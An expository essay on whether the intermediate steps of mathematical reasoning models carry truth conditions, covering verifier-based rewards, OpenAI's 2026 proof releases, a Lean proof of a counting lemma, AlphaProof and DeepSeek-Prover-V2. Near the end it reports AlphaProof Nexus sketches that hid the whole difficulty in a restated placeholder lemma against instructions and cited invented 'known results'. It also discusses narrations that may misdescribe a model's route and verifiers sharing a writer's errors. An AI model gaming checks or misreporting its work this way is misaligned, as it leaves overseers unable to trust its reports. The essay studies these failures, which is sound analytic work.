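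Repeated assessment helps with errors that the verifier sometimes detects. If it has a 5% chance of detecting a flaw on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, the chance that 64 attempts all miss it is 0.95⁶⁴, or about 4%. If it can never detect the flaw, every attempt will miss it. The labelling rule would then give the flawed proof a 1 and train the next verifier to accept it.

Suppose that the writer and the verifier both accept the lemma "16 divides n² − 1 for every odd n". The writer is rewarded, but the lemma is false, since 3² − 1 is 8, and the verifier has made a mistake. That seems to rule out the first reading, because a verdict that can be wrong can't be what makes a step true. The truth conditions come from the mathematical English that both roles learned, and the verifier only enforces them, sometimes badly.

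A shared misuse of words is a harder case. Suppose the writer put "16 divides" wherever 8 divides, and the verifier accepted the phrase whenever 8 divided and rejected it only when 8 did not. The phrase would then work well between the two. On Millikan's account, there would be some reason to say that it had come to mean divisibility by 8 in their private dialect, and that the lemma was true. Only outside readers could object, which is why the expert marks at the start and end of the project matter so much.

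The competition results offer limited reassurance. Shao and colleagues report that the proofs of the fully solved problems passed all 64 assessments, and that on the others the writer typically identified the genuine faults. Gauging shared errors would also require knowing how often experts rejected a proof that had passed every assessment. The report doesn't settle that, and the three contests have only 24 problems in total.

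### The unit distance proof and its rewritten reasoning

The verifier reads the finished proof and the self-assessment, but not the trace that the writer produced before them. It therefore checks the steps of the written proof, while the steps of the trace are in much the same position as R1-Zero's. A false start or an unnecessary calculation in the trace isn't penalized if the proof that follows is good.

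The strongest systems of 2026 have moved from competition problems to open research questions. On 20 May, OpenAI (2026) announced that one of its models had disproved a conjecture about the unit distance problem. Paul Erdős asked in 1946 how many pairs among n points in the plane can be one unit apart. He conjectured that the largest possible number grows like n to a power that approaches 1. The model's proof constructs, for infinitely many n, arrangements with at least n^(1+δ) such pairs, for some fixed δ > 0. Will Sawin, a mathematician at Princeton, then showed that δ can be 0.014.

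The final answer is only that the conjecture is false, which a guess could have got right. All the value is in the construction, which nine outside mathematicians checked, shortened and wrote a commentary on, according to The Decoder's *The first AI proof worthy of math's top journal landed*. Judged by human readers, the steps of that proof are about as secure as they can be without formalisation.

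OpenAI offers an "abridged version" of the model's chain of thought. Quanta Magazine reports that two human experts produced it with the help of Codex, another OpenAI model. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI nevertheless told the magazine that the company had released the chain of thought and that anyone could look at it.

The editors wrote the summary for people to read, so its sentences are true or false in the ordinary way. But the summary could leave out a harmless false lemma in the raw trace, or pages of text that contributed nothing. We can also infer little from the proof's soundness about how many false steps the model wrote on the way.

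OpenAI went a little further in August, with ten results from an internal version of GPT-6 Astra. People prepared the manuscripts together with the model, which then formalised each argument in the proof assistant Lean. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* also promises, for each result, a model's "narration of its thinking process". A narration describes both the mathematics and what the model did, but the Lean proof checks only the mathematics. A narration could therefore be mathematically correct and still describe a route to the proof that the model never took.

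### The 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI announced a much larger set of results from an internal model in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. The release has 722 manuscripts in 372 families of related results, and came from an evaluation with about 4,000 problems. It includes abridged summaries of the reasoning for ten of the families, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. OpenAI calls these summaries "reasoning traces", a label that Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) reject as spurious in *On mass-produced math*. For the other 362 families, readers have only the written proofs.

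OpenAI warned that the results were at different stages of verification and that those without a Lean proof might contain errors, as Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports. A day after the release, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error, which invalidated an argument in one of them and a construction that the other two relied on, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). It also revised fourteen others. Unlike the false lemma in the counting problem, the sign error invalidated work that depended on it.

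Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the proofs to be right or repairable, but some to contain errors that may be serious. He worries mainly about those without Lean proofs, as Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician describes a senior colleague who found one paper so unintelligible that, as a journal editor, he would have thrown it away. When she asked another OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, about one of the high-profile results, the answer she got was that it was "a serious hallucination". We can't tell from that answer alone whether the criticism is correct.

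Unintelligible proofs complicate the idea that readers hold steps to their meaning, because a reader who can't follow a step can't say what would make it false. Lean can still check such a proof, and 42% of the main results came with a complete Lean proof. But Leech and colleagues noted on 10 October that nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements match the original problems. Lean can't confirm this, because the comparison requires someone who understands both the formal statement and the English one.

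## A Lean proof of the counting lemma: what is checked at each step

A proof assistant is a program that checks proofs written in a formal language. Leonardo de Moura started Lean, one of the best-known proof assistants, at Microsoft Research in 2013. According to The Lean Language Reference, the project's goal is to combine automation with a small checking program that other people can implement independently. Unlike DeepSeek's verifier, Lean doesn't have to understand a proof to mark it, because the author supplies a derivation for every statement in a form that a program can check.

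### The lemma in Lean

The lemma is that 8 divides n² − 1 for every odd n. This proof checks each possible remainder of n after division by 8. It is a sketch and is not known to compile, but a reader can check all of its algebra by hand.

```lean
import Mathlib.Tactic

theorem counting_lemma (n : ℤ) (hn : Odd n) : 8 ∣ n ^ 2 - 1 := by     -- 1
  obtain ⟨m, hm⟩ := hn                                                 -- 2
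  have hr : n % 8 = 1 ∨ n % 8 = 3 ∨ n % 8 = 5 ∨ n % 8 = 7 := by omega  -- 3
  obtain ⟨k, hk⟩ : ∃ k, n = 8 * k + n % 8 := ⟨n / 8, by omega⟩         -- 4
  rcases hr with r | r | r | r                                         -- 5
  · exact ⟨8 * k ^ 2 + 2 * k, by rw [hk, r]; ring⟩                     -- 6
  · exact ⟨8 * k ^ 2 + 6 * k + 1, by rw [hk, r]; ring⟩                 -- 7
  · exact ⟨8 * k ^ 2 + 10 * k + 3, by rw [hk, r]; ring⟩                -- 8
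  · exact ⟨8 * k ^ 2 + 14 * k + 6, by rw [hk, r]; ring⟩                -- 9
```

Line 1 states the lemma. The variable n is an integer (ℤ), `hn` names the hypothesis that n is odd, and the bar means "divides". The instructions for building the proof come after the word `by`.

Line 2 uses the definition of "odd". In Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, n is odd if n = 2m + 1 for some m, as the search engine Loogle shows. The line introduces such an m and names the equation `hm`.

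Line 3 uses `have` to introduce the intermediate statement that n leaves a remainder of 1, 3, 5 or 7 when divided by 8 (the sign ∨ means "or"). `omega`, a procedure for simple arithmetic on whole numbers, proves this statement from `hm`. Line 4 gives the name k to the whole-number part of n/8, so n is 8k plus the remainder.

Line 5 splits the proof into four cases. At the start of the second, Lean displays this *proof state*:

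```lean
n m : ℤ
hm : n = 2 * m + 1
k : ℤ
hk : n = 8 * k + n % 8
r : n % 8 = 3
⊢ 8 ∣ n ^ 2 - 1
```

The proof can use everything above the last line. The last line, after the sign ⊢, is the *goal*, the statement that still needs a proof.

Lines 6 to 9 each finish a case. For Lean, 8 divides a number if the number equals 8c for some c, so each line supplies a c and a proof of the equation. In the second case n is 8k + 3, and

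$$(8k+3)^2-1 = 64k^2+48k+8 = 8\,(8k^2+6k+1).$$

The instruction `rw` substitutes 8k + 3 for n, and `ring` checks the algebra.

The sound trace proved the same lemma from two consecutive even numbers. In *Int/Nat casting*, a discussion that MacDonald (2024) started, the mathematician Kevin Buzzard gives a formal proof with only two cases, since every odd number is 4x + 1 or 4x + 3. Michael Stoll's proof in the same discussion works with remainders and has Lean check all eight values of a in (2a + 1)².

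### Tactics, `sorry` and the kernel

Instructions such as `omega`, `rcases` and `ring` are *tactics*, which the Lean Language Reference's *Tactic Proofs* describes as programs that modify a proof state. A tactic either succeeds, possibly leaving further goals, or fails. Line 5 succeeds and leaves four goals, while line 6 succeeds and leaves none of its own. The proof is complete when no goals remain.

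The tactics build a *proof term*, a single expression in Lean's underlying logic. The *kernel*, a small separate part of Lean, then checks whether that expression proves the stated theorem. This separate check makes the result more trustworthy, because the tactics are large, complicated programs that may contain bugs. If a bug in `omega` produced a bad proof term, the kernel should reject it. According to *Tactic Proofs*, the worst outcome is a confusing error message. *Type Checking in Lean 4* adds that people can extract the proof term and check it outside Lean.

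`sorry` is a placeholder for a missing proof. It closes any goal, with a warning, so a writer can put `sorry` in three of the four cases and work on the remaining one. It rests on an axiom that, according to Lean's documentation, "can be used to prove anything", so a finished proof must not contain it. The command `#print axioms` lists the axioms a theorem depends on, which reveals any `sorry` in an earlier lemma the theorem uses.

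A person can also use `sorry` to state a theorem before proving it. Gu (2024), in *Number theory proof*, posted the theorem that 8ⁿ + 47 is never prime, with `sorry` in place of the proof, and asked for help proving it. The formal statement was already precise enough to be true or false.

### The four traces in Lean

The sound trace's lemma now has a formal proof, at least in sketch. The other traces go as follows.

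Suppose the proof includes the line `have h16 : 16 ∣ n ^ 2 - 1`. Everything the proof needs follows from this line, but `have` creates a separate goal, and this one has no proof. When n = 3, n² − 1 is 8, which is not a multiple of 16. More generally, if n leaves a remainder of 3 or 5 when divided by 8, then n² − 1 is 8 more than a multiple of 16. If the remainder is 1 or 7, the same line can be proved. For instance, (8k + 1)² − 1 = 16(4k² + k). The formula can be true in one case and false in another because a statement inside a proof is about whatever satisfies the hypotheses listed above it.

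Someone formalising this trace would have to prove that 8 does not divide 1² − 1, which is false because 1² − 1 = 0 = 8 × 0, and that there are 16 odd numbers from 1 to 30, which is false because there are 15. Each error stops the proof where it occurs, so the two cannot cancel out. The tactic `decide`, which calculates whether a statement is true, may also report that these statements are false, as its error message does for 1 ≠ 1 in an example in The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof*.

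If the writer covers both errors with `sorry`, Lean accepts the subtraction 16 − 1 = 15. It could also accept a proof that the answer is 14, because the claim about 0 contradicts ordinary arithmetic and a contradiction can be used to prove anything. Hilbert required consistency for this reason.

**The unused line.** Lean accepts the line `have aside : 30 = 2 * 3 * 5 := by norm_num`, although nothing uses it (`norm_num` is a tactic for calculations with numbers). Lean can warn about unused names. Theorem Proving in Lean 4, the standard textbook, shows such a warning for an unused variable in a function in its chapter *Tactics*. The warning doesn't block the proof. If the equation were 30 = 4 · 7, Lean would report an error, and the theorem would lack a complete proof until someone removed the line.

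### Truth conditions without a contribution

If steps got their truth conditions only from the final-answer reward, the idle remark would have no truth conditions in the counting problem, and those of the false lemma would depend on which other questions the model might be given.

In Lean, `16 ∣ n ^ 2 - 1` means that n² − 1 = 16c for some integer c, whatever theorem it appears in. The remark about 30 also has a definite meaning, though it contributes nothing to the proof. The definitions used in each proposition of a Lean proof fix its truth condition before anyone looks for a proof.

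Acceptance by the kernel is good evidence that a statement is true, but rejection alone is weak evidence that it is false, because the kernel checks a proof and can reject a bad proof of a true statement. If line 7 had supplied 8k² + 6k + 2, `ring` would have failed, since 8 times that number is 8 more than n² − 1. The equation on that line would be false, but 8 would still divide n² − 1. A failed tactic is even weaker evidence, because a different tactic might have worked.

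Truth conditions in the philosophers' sense, as sets of possible circumstances, still don't distinguish one true mathematical statement from another. Lean has a version of this problem because one of its three standard axioms, `propext`, makes any two equivalent statements equal. The lemma and the remark about 30 are both true, and therefore equivalent, so Lean can prove that they are the same proposition. But this requires a proof of the lemma first, and the kernel won't accept a proof of the remark in its place.

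Lean sometimes draws finer distinctions than its users would like. Buzzard complains in MacDonald's discussion that Lean has three ways of talking about remainders, which "say basically the same thing", and that half of Stoll's proof just moves between them. Lean requires a proof of these moves, even though a reader who regards the three as the same statement would not. So a formal step may be more specific than the thought a person would express with it.

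### Which intermediate states can be true or false

A Lean proof keeps apart several things that run together in a written trace.

| Intermediate state | Example | True or false? | What Lean requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated lemma | the `have` in line 3 | yes | a proof |
| Goal | 8 ∣ n² − 1 | yes, but not yet asserted | a proof before the end |
| Case hypothesis | n leaves remainder 3 | yes, but only supposed | nothing, within its case |
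| Tactic | `ring` | no, it works or fails | that it runs successfully |
| Abandoned branch | a deleted attempt | its statements are | nothing |

A goal is a proposition that remains to be proved, and it may be false. A tactic can therefore succeed without making progress. *Theorem Proving in Lean 4* gives an example that starts with the true statement 2 + 3 = 5. The tactic `generalize` can replace the 3 with an arbitrary number x, but the new goal, 2 + x = 5, is impossible to prove.

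Some goals aren't yet complete statements. Suppose the goal is i < k, and the hypotheses are i < j and j < k. The Lean Language Reference's *Reading Proof States* explains that a tactic can replace this goal with two, i < ?m and ?m < k, where ?m is a middle value not yet chosen. Until ?m is chosen, i < ?m has no definite truth condition. Written reasoning also passes through states like this, when a solver decides to find some bound without knowing which, but Lean at least marks the missing value.

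Case hypotheses are the formal counterpart of "suppose n is odd". *Reading Proof States* says that the assumptions in a proof state may be statements "that are presumed true". The hypothesis that n leaves a remainder of 3 appears only in the second case, and Lean reports an error if that case ends without a complete proof. In the proof term, the case becomes a function that takes a proof that the remainder is 3 and returns a proof that 8 divides n² − 1, so closing the case establishes only this conditional.

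A case hypothesis can also be impossible. A longer version of the proof might split into cases for all eight remainders of n modulo 8, including 0. In the 0 case, `r` would mean that n is a multiple of 8 and `hm` that n is odd, and `omega` could close the goal by deriving a contradiction.

Tactics are instructions, which *Theorem Proving in Lean 4* compares to advice like "unfold the definition, apply the previous lemma, and simplify" that tells a reader how to find a proof. Such advice can be good or bad, but nobody would call it true or false. Much of a reasoning model's trace is of this kind ("let's try small cases", "factor first"), and it seems a mistake to look for truth conditions there, because these steps make no claims. In success semantics terms, they have only conditions under which they work.

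Lean settles least about the states in abandoned branches. MacDonald, a beginner, had a theorem that every natural number is even or odd and wanted the same for integers. He started by splitting the integers into two kinds, as Lean's definition does, and got stuck on the first, although what he needed there was true. Buzzard suggested using the absolute value instead. If MacDonald had taken that route and deleted his first attempt, the finished file would have shown no sign of it, and the kernel would never have checked it. The statements in the deleted attempt would still have had truth conditions, because their meanings come from Lean's definitions. That he gave up on them is not evidence either way about whether they were true.

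### When the formal statement isn't the intended one

In *Validating a Lean Proof*, the Lean Language Reference distinguishes whether a theorem has a valid proof from what the theorem's statement means. A pair of blue ticks in the editor indicates a valid proof, but the reference adds that this check is meaningful only if the formal statement corresponds to the intended informal meaning.

Subtraction is a common source of error in Lean. The sketch uses integers, but someone formalizing a problem about "whole numbers from 1 to 30" might choose Lean's natural numbers, ℕ, which start at 0 and have no negatives, so 0 − 1 is 0. At n = 0, n² − 1 is then also 0, which 8 divides, and the sound trace's claim that 8 never divides n² − 1 for even n becomes false. Over the integers, n² − 1 is −1 at n = 0, and the claim holds. The original problem is unaffected because it starts at 1. If it asked about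 0 to 30, the count would be 15 over the integers and 16 over ℕ, and the kernel would accept a correct proof of either.

*Visored* (2026), a system for writing proofs in a restricted form of English, discusses an example of the same trap. The problem assumes that 6x leaves a remainder of 1 after division by m, and that m divides x − 6². Over the integers, these assumptions imply that m divides 215. In ℕ, though, x − 36 is 0 whenever x is below 36, so the second assumption holds for every such x. With x = 6 and m = 35, both assumptions are true in ℕ, but 35 doesn't divide 215. The writer has to know to switch to the integers. *MechMath* (2026), a system for automated proving, puts a warning about this at the top of its list of Lean hints.

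A statement that doesn't say what its writer meant is easier to notice when it is also false. In Midwood (2023), in *Odd number mod eight*, a student tried to prove that if an odd number's remainder after division by 8 is not 1, it must be 3 or 5. Another user replied, "Take a = 7." The student had meant to exclude −1 as well and added that condition, but in Lean this remainder is never −1, so he had to write 7 instead. The final version had a proof.

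A wrong statement that happens to be provable is worse, because Lean accepts the proof. If the false lemma, which assumes that n is odd, also assumed that n is even, no number would satisfy both hypotheses. Lean would then accept a proof that 16 divides n² − 1, and the ticks would look the same as for any other theorem. To catch the error, a reader would have to notice that the theorem applies to no numbers.

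The formal steps may also differ from the steps they are supposed to formalise. *ProofFlow* (2025), a method for translating written proofs into Lean, uses nearly the same lemma as an example: if n is odd, n² leaves a remainder of 1 after division by 8. In the written proof, the third step depends on the second. One version of the method produced Lean code that proved the second step but derived the third from the first. Each statement was formal and the conclusion was right, but the code did not show whether the written step 3 follows from step 2. A formal proof can also skip the steps altogether. Lean could probably settle the original counting problem by testing all 30 numbers, with no lemma or case split.

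*Validating a Lean Proof* groups unreviewed proofs by AI models with possibly malicious code, because a Lean file can contain programs that change how Lean interprets a statement. For such proofs it recommends a tool called comparator. A person writes the theorem statement in a trusted file, and comparator checks that the submitted proof proves exactly that statement. The reference lists human error in the trusted statement among the remaining risks.

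### Whose content is it?

One might object that none of this content belongs to the model. People defined ℤ, "odd" and "divides", designed the kernel, and decide what the theorem should say. If a program typing random symbols happened to produce the sketch above, each line would mean what it means now. On this view, when a language model writes `have hr`, the truth condition of that line depends on Lean and not on the model.

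The objection is right that the truth conditions come from Lean's definitions. The meaning is borrowed again, this time from those definitions instead of from ordinary English. The kernel doesn't supply it either, since it would accept the same proof if "odd" were renamed "blue" throughout, as long as the definition stayed the same.

The objection doesn't restore the idea that steps get their truth conditions from their contribution to the answer, because the alternative source it proposes also gives truth conditions to idle steps and false lemmas. The model also does more than copy. Usually, a person states the theorem and the model chooses the intermediate statements, which may be sentences nobody has written before. If the model also writes a new definition, that definition fixes what later lines mean, though only in terms of notions already in the library.

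Formal language also makes the borrowing more secure. R1-Zero's use of "divides" could have drifted during training, but if a model uses Lean's symbol for "divides" in its own way, its proofs will fail unless that use happens to agree with the definition in every case it tries. This isn't specific to Lean. The Intuitionistic Logic Explorer's *Theorem sqoddm1div8z* (2021) proves the counting lemma in Metamath, in the form that (N² − 1)/8 is an integer if 2 doesn't divide N.

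The objection leaves open whether a model that writes such a step represents what the step means. Suppose two models both supply 8k² + 6k + 2 in line 7, and `ring` fails. The first model expands the product, sees that it is 8 too large, and changes the 2 to a 1. The second changes the last number at random until Lean accepts the line. Only the first uses the meaning of the equation, since the second would do the same with any other formula. Both end up with the same file, and Lean accepts every line of it, so the proof alone can't show which model wrote it.

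## AlphaProof and DeepSeek-Prover-V2: training on the verdict of a proof assistant

Researchers call a model that writes formal proofs a *prover*. A developer can train one much as DeepSeek trained R1-Zero, using Lean to give a reward of 1 for a proof it accepts and 0 for anything else. This requires no stored answers, and a proof that contains a false lemma can't earn the reward. But the model still gets only one reward per attempt, and that reward doesn't depend on which steps contributed to the proof.

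### AlphaProof's search over tactics

Google DeepMind (2024) announced AlphaProof and the geometry system AlphaGeometry 2 in July 2024. Together they solved four of the six problems at that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, a silver-medal performance. Hubert, Mehta, Sartran and colleagues described AlphaProof's method in *Nature* in November 2025. According to Nature Asia, Hubert and colleagues acknowledge limits on other kinds of difficult problems.

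DeepMind released neither the code nor the data. Kripner and Straka (2026), in *NanoProof*, built a small open prover whose search closely follows AlphaProof's, and their account explains how it works:

1. The search begins with the theorem as its only goal.
2. It picks a promising unfinished proof state, and the model proposes several tactics for it.
3. Lean runs each tactic at once. The search drops the ones that fail and adds the states that the others produce to a tree.
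4. The *critic*, a second kind of prediction by the prover, estimates how much proof remains from a state. The search passes these estimates back up the tree and uses them to choose where to work next.
5. A proof is complete when every goal in it has a tactic that closes it or reduces it to goals that also have proofs.

A tactic can leave several goals, as the four-way case split did in the Lean proof of the counting lemma. The search can work on each goal separately, but it must prove all four to prove the theorem. The reward for a finished proof is −d, where d is the depth of its tree, so a shallower proof gets a higher reward.

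In the counting lemma, lines 2 to 5 follow one another, and lines 6 to 9 each close one case. If each line counts as one tactic, the proof uses eight tactics but is only five deep, so its reward is −5. The critic estimates the same quantity for the rest of the proof. Just before the case split, the correct value is −2, one for the split and one for closing a case. If the third case needed six tactics, the value before the split would be −7, and the other three cases wouldn't affect it. *AlphaProof Paper* (domrigby, 2025), a set of notes on a blog post by Julian Schrittwieser, also describes AlphaProof as passing back the value of the hardest part of a split.

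Idle steps did not affect R1-Zero's reward, but some of them lower this one. If the proof also stated `have aside : 30 = 2 * 3 * 5` before the split, its depth would be six and its reward −6. The same line would not change the reward if it were in a branch shorter than its neighbours.

The penalty on steps doesn't remove all the unnecessary ones. In one representative run, Kripner and Straka could shorten 59% of the proofs that had more than one tactic. Their program removes a tactic and reruns the rest in Lean. If the proof still works, the tactic was unnecessary. The test resembles experiments that delete sentences from reasoning traces, but its result is cleaner because Lean can't silently fill a gap as a language model can. Kripner and Straka also found that 18% of otherwise valid tactics led back to a goal the search was already trying to prove.

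### Near to a proof, or true?

The critic's estimate reflects how many successive tactics are needed to prove a goal, not how likely the goal is to be true. The goal 30 = 2 · 3 · 5 has a value of −1, the highest possible, because one tactic closes it. A deep theorem whose proof takes forty successive tactics has a value of −40, although it is just as true. If the prover learns a shorter proof, the correct estimate for that theorem rises.

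A false goal, such as the claim that 16 divides n² − 1 for every odd n, has no proof and therefore no depth for the critic to predict. NanoProof's training examples come from human proofs and the prover's own successes, so its critic never sees a false goal labeled as false. The critic will still assign a number to a false goal. That number may be low if false goals resemble hard ones, but a low number is also correct for a true goal with a long proof.

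The estimated depth of the proof tree also differs from a probability of success. The depth depends only on the goal with the deepest proof, while the chance of success falls with each goal that might fail. If a tactic leaves four goals, and the prover has an independent 90% chance of proving each, its chance of proving all four is about 66%.

AlphaProof has a separate and much better way to test whether a statement is true, which is to try to prove its negation. When another system sends it a subgoal, it can return a proof, a disproof or a failure, which leaves the question open. A disproof of the false lemma would be short, since n = 3 is a counterexample.

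Lean checks every tactic during the search, and the critic only guides the choice among states that Lean has already allowed. But in NanoProof's training loop, only finished proofs become examples for the next round. If the prover establishes a useful lemma but can't finish the theorem, the model learns nothing from the lemma, even though Lean has verified it.

### Planned lemmas in DeepSeek-Prover-V2

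AlphaProof receives the proof state after each tactic. Other provers write the whole proof and only then submit it to Lean, and DeepSeek-Prover-V2 is one of these. Ren, Shao and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-Prover-V2*, prepared its first training examples by dividing hard theorems into lemmas:

1. DeepSeek-V3, a general language model, reasons about the theorem in ordinary language. It then writes a Lean sketch, a series of `have` statements that each end in `sorry`.
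2. Each `have` statement becomes a small theorem of its own, with the earlier ones as premises.
3. A prover with 7 billion parameters tries to prove the small theorems.
4. If it proves them all, their proofs replace the placeholders, and the result is a proof of the original theorem.
5. The finished proof, attached to DeepSeek-V3's reasoning, becomes a training example.

Ren and colleagues used only theorems that the small prover couldn't prove in one go, which gave them hundreds of examples. If DeepSeek-V3 had planned a proof of the counting lemma around the claim about 16, the small prover could never have filled that placeholder, and the plan would not have reached the training set.

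The small theorems also served as training problems. The prover could therefore learn from a lemma's verified proof even when the larger theorem remained unproved, unlike in NanoProof's loop. But a later lemma takes the earlier ones as premises, so its proof shows only that it holds if they do. If one of those premises is the false lemma, stated for all odd numbers, *any* later lemma follows.

The next stage used GRPO with 32 attempts at each of 256 theorems per round. An attempt earned 1 if Lean accepted its proof and 0 if not. The model often planned lemmas in its reasoning and then wrote a proof with a different structure, so early in training Ren and colleagues added a *consistency reward* that penalised proofs for leaving out any of the planned `have` lemmas. They report, without giving numbers, that this made proofs more accurate, especially on theorems that take several steps.

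The consistency reward discourages a model from planning some false lemmas. If a model plans the lemma about 16, it must either include it, which makes the proof fail, or drop it and incur the penalty. The best strategy is to plan only what it can prove. The reward doesn't discourage true lemmas that the proof doesn't need, however, since the model can plan, prove and include them without losing any reward. A model could also avoid the penalty by planning fewer lemmas and doing the difficult part inside one long tactic block.

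The largest version of DeepSeek-Prover-V2, with 671 billion parameters, proved 82.4% of the test problems in MiniF2F, a set of formalised competition and school problems, within 32 attempts each. With 8,192 attempts it reached 88.9%. It also proved 49 of 658 problems from past Putnam competitions. Making thousands of attempts is reasonable here because Lean can check each one automatically, whereas a person would have to check informal proofs by hand.

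### The reasoning before the Lean code

DeepSeek-Prover-V2 can write its Lean proof directly or reason in ordinary language first. Reasoning first raised the large model's score on MiniF2F from 73.8% to 82.4% with 32 attempts per problem, and raised the average length of its output from 762 tokens to 6,752. If the Lean code is about equally long in both modes, nearly nine tenths of the longer output is text that Lean never checks.

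Suppose the model falsely reasons that 16 divides n² − 1 for every odd n, then writes a Lean proof that goes through the four remainders and mentions only 8. Lean accepts the proof, so the attempt earns a reward of 1, and GRPO gives the sentence about 16 the same positive advantage as every line of the code. This is the same problem as in the earlier false-lemma trace, except that the reward depends on a formal proof instead of the answer 15.

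The situation is somewhat better than for R1-Zero, though. A model can reach 15 by luck or by two errors that cancel, but it can hardly produce a valid proof that way. Any informal step that the model translates into Lean must also pass Lean's check, so over many theorems the reward should favour informal steps that translate into provable ones. The false lemma gets through in this example only because the model silently replaced it when writing the code. The gain from 73.8% to 82.4% doesn't show how often models do this, since it comes from the reasoning as a whole.

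Checking the reasoning itself requires a separate judge. *AIProver* (2026) translates written research proofs into Lean, whose kernel checks the formal proof. A judge then checks that the formal proof follows the strategy of the written one, including its intermediate lemmas, and adds no new assumptions. Such a judge could catch the sentence about 16, but it could also miss the same errors as the model it is judging, as DeepSeekMath-V2's verifier might.

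### Newer provers and AlphaProof Nexus

Scores have risen quickly since. Kripner and Straka cite 99.6% on MiniF2F for Seed-Prover, which leaves almost no room to show further progress on that benchmark. Their own NanoProof scores 50.8% within 16 attempts, using less than a ten-thousandth of AlphaProof's computing. *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* (2026) reports that Seed-Prover 1.5 solved 11 of the 12 problems in the 2025 Putnam competition, while AxiomProver and Numina-Lean-Agent solved all 12. It also credits Harmonic's Aristotle with gold-medal performance on the 2025 Olympiad problems.

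*Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* (Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues, 2026) describes AlphaProof Nexus, a system in which Gemini 3.1 Pro drafts Lean sketches and can send the missing parts to AlphaProof. The system proved 9 of 353 open problems posed by Paul Erdős, at a few hundred dollars each, and 44 of 492 conjectures about integer sequences. A simpler version that used only Gemini and Lean's error messages later solved the same nine Erdős problems, but cost more on the hardest ones.

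One of the nine concerns two sets of whole numbers, those whose base-3 digits are all 0 or 1 and those whose base-4 digits are all 0 or 1. The problem is whether the sums of a number from each set make up a positive share of all whole numbers, in the sense of *lower density*. The paper's example begins with a sketch that answers yes, but the sketch relies on a false placeholder lemma, which states that the density is positive.

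The model then answered no. AlphaProof proved three supporting lemmas but failed on the one that contained the main difficulty. The model split that lemma, stating separately that some powers of 3 and 4 lie close together and that this leaves gaps among the sums, and AlphaProof then completed the proof.

Lean doesn't score partial progress in a sketch with placeholders, so the full system uses other models to compare unfinished sketches in pairs for plausibility, clarity and novelty. It turns the results into Elo ratings, as in chess, and uses them to choose which sketches to return to.

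Tsoukalas and colleagues examined the highest-rated sketches from a sample of problems that the system failed to solve. Often, a sketch left the whole difficulty of the problem in a single placeholder lemma that restated the target in slightly different words, even though the system had been instructed not to do this. Other sketches relied on lemmas that the system presented as known results from the literature, but a manual check found that it had invented them. The sketches looked good to a reader and had not been penalized for their unproved lemmas.

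Quanta Magazine counts AlphaProof Nexus among the systems that work partly because ordinary software checks what the model writes. When asked whether Lean had played a similar role in the unit distance proof, Bubeck of OpenAI dismissed the question, saying that people don't use Lean when they reason. That is true of most people, but mathematicians do check one another's reasoning.

### Rewarding individual tactics

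Lean reports an error at the tactic where it occurs, so a training program could reward tactics one at a time. Kim and Yun (2026) did this in *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean* with two small provers that write only Lean code. Every tactic in an accepted proof scores 1. In a rejected proof, each tactic before the first error scores −0.05, and the failing tactic and everything after it score −0.1.

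The program subtracts the group's average whole-proof reward from these scores and adds the result to the ordinary GRPO advantage, but only on the first token of each tactic. That token usually names the tactic, and Kim and Yun argue that the model makes its choice there. Spreading the credit over the whole tactic worked less well.

Suppose Lean accepts two of four attempts at a theorem. GRPO gives +1 to the accepted proofs and −1 to the rejected ones. The average reward is 0.5, so the first token of a tactic gets these totals:

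- in an accepted proof: 1 + (1 − 0.5) = +1.5
- in a rejected proof, before the error: −1 + (−0.05 − 0.5) = −1.55
- in a rejected proof, from the error on: −1 + (−0.1 − 0.5) = −1.6

A correct lemma in a rejected proof is therefore discouraged almost as strongly as the tactic that broke the proof. The scheme matters more when all four attempts fail, because ordinary GRPO then gives every token 0 and the model learns nothing, whereas the tactic scores still differ (−0.05 versus −0.1).

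The table shows the percentage of problems that one of the two provers proved within 64 attempts. ProofNet is a set of undergraduate exercises.

| Further training | MiniF2F | ProofNet |
|---|---|---|
| None | 56.7 | 19.1 |
| Whole-proof reward only | 57.9 | 19.0 |
| Tactic scores only | 56.8 | 17.9 |
| Both | 59.2 | 19.0 |
| Both, with −0.1 for every tactic in a rejected proof | 58.7 | 18.1 |

The combined reward beats the whole-proof reward by 1.3 points on MiniF2F, or about three of the 244 test problems, and has no advantage on ProofNet, though Kim and Yun describe it as consistently better. The last two rows bear most directly on truth, because they differ only in whether a valid tactic in a failed proof gets a lighter penalty. The difference is about one problem on MiniF2F and two on ProofNet, and with 32 attempts the MiniF2F result went the other way. So there is little evidence yet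 that crediting valid steps in failed proofs helps.

Even on their own, the tactic scores do not reward only truth, since a tactic's score depends on whether the whole proof passed. Training on them alone stalled early, which Kim and Yun attribute to the lack of an overall goal.

The scores can also penalize correct steps. If line 7 of the counting lemma has the wrong constant, the second case fails, but the proofs of the third and fourth cases on lines 8 and 9 are still correct. They score −0.1 because they come after the first error. Kim and Yun defend the rule because the model wrote those lines after an invalid passage, and performance fell when they dropped the rule. That seems a good reason to penalize true steps in training, and also a reason not to read the scores as a measure of truth.

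Kim and Yun examine one failure on an Olympiad problem that asks for every function f on the integers with f(2a) + 2f(b) = f(f(a + b)). Their trained model substituted nine pairs of small numbers, simplified the results, and called `omega`, which can't handle an unknown function. The substitutions were all correct but brought the proof no closer. Kim and Yun treat them as unpunished. Their formula does give each one −0.05 and a share of the penalty for the failed proof, but any valid tactic in their place would have received the same.

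The systems compare as follows.

| System | What Lean checks | What earns credit | What nothing checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaProof | each tactic, during the search | finished proofs, with more for shallow ones | the critic's estimates |
| DeepSeek-Prover-V2 | the finished proof | the finished proof and, early on, keeping the planned lemmas | the informal reasoning |
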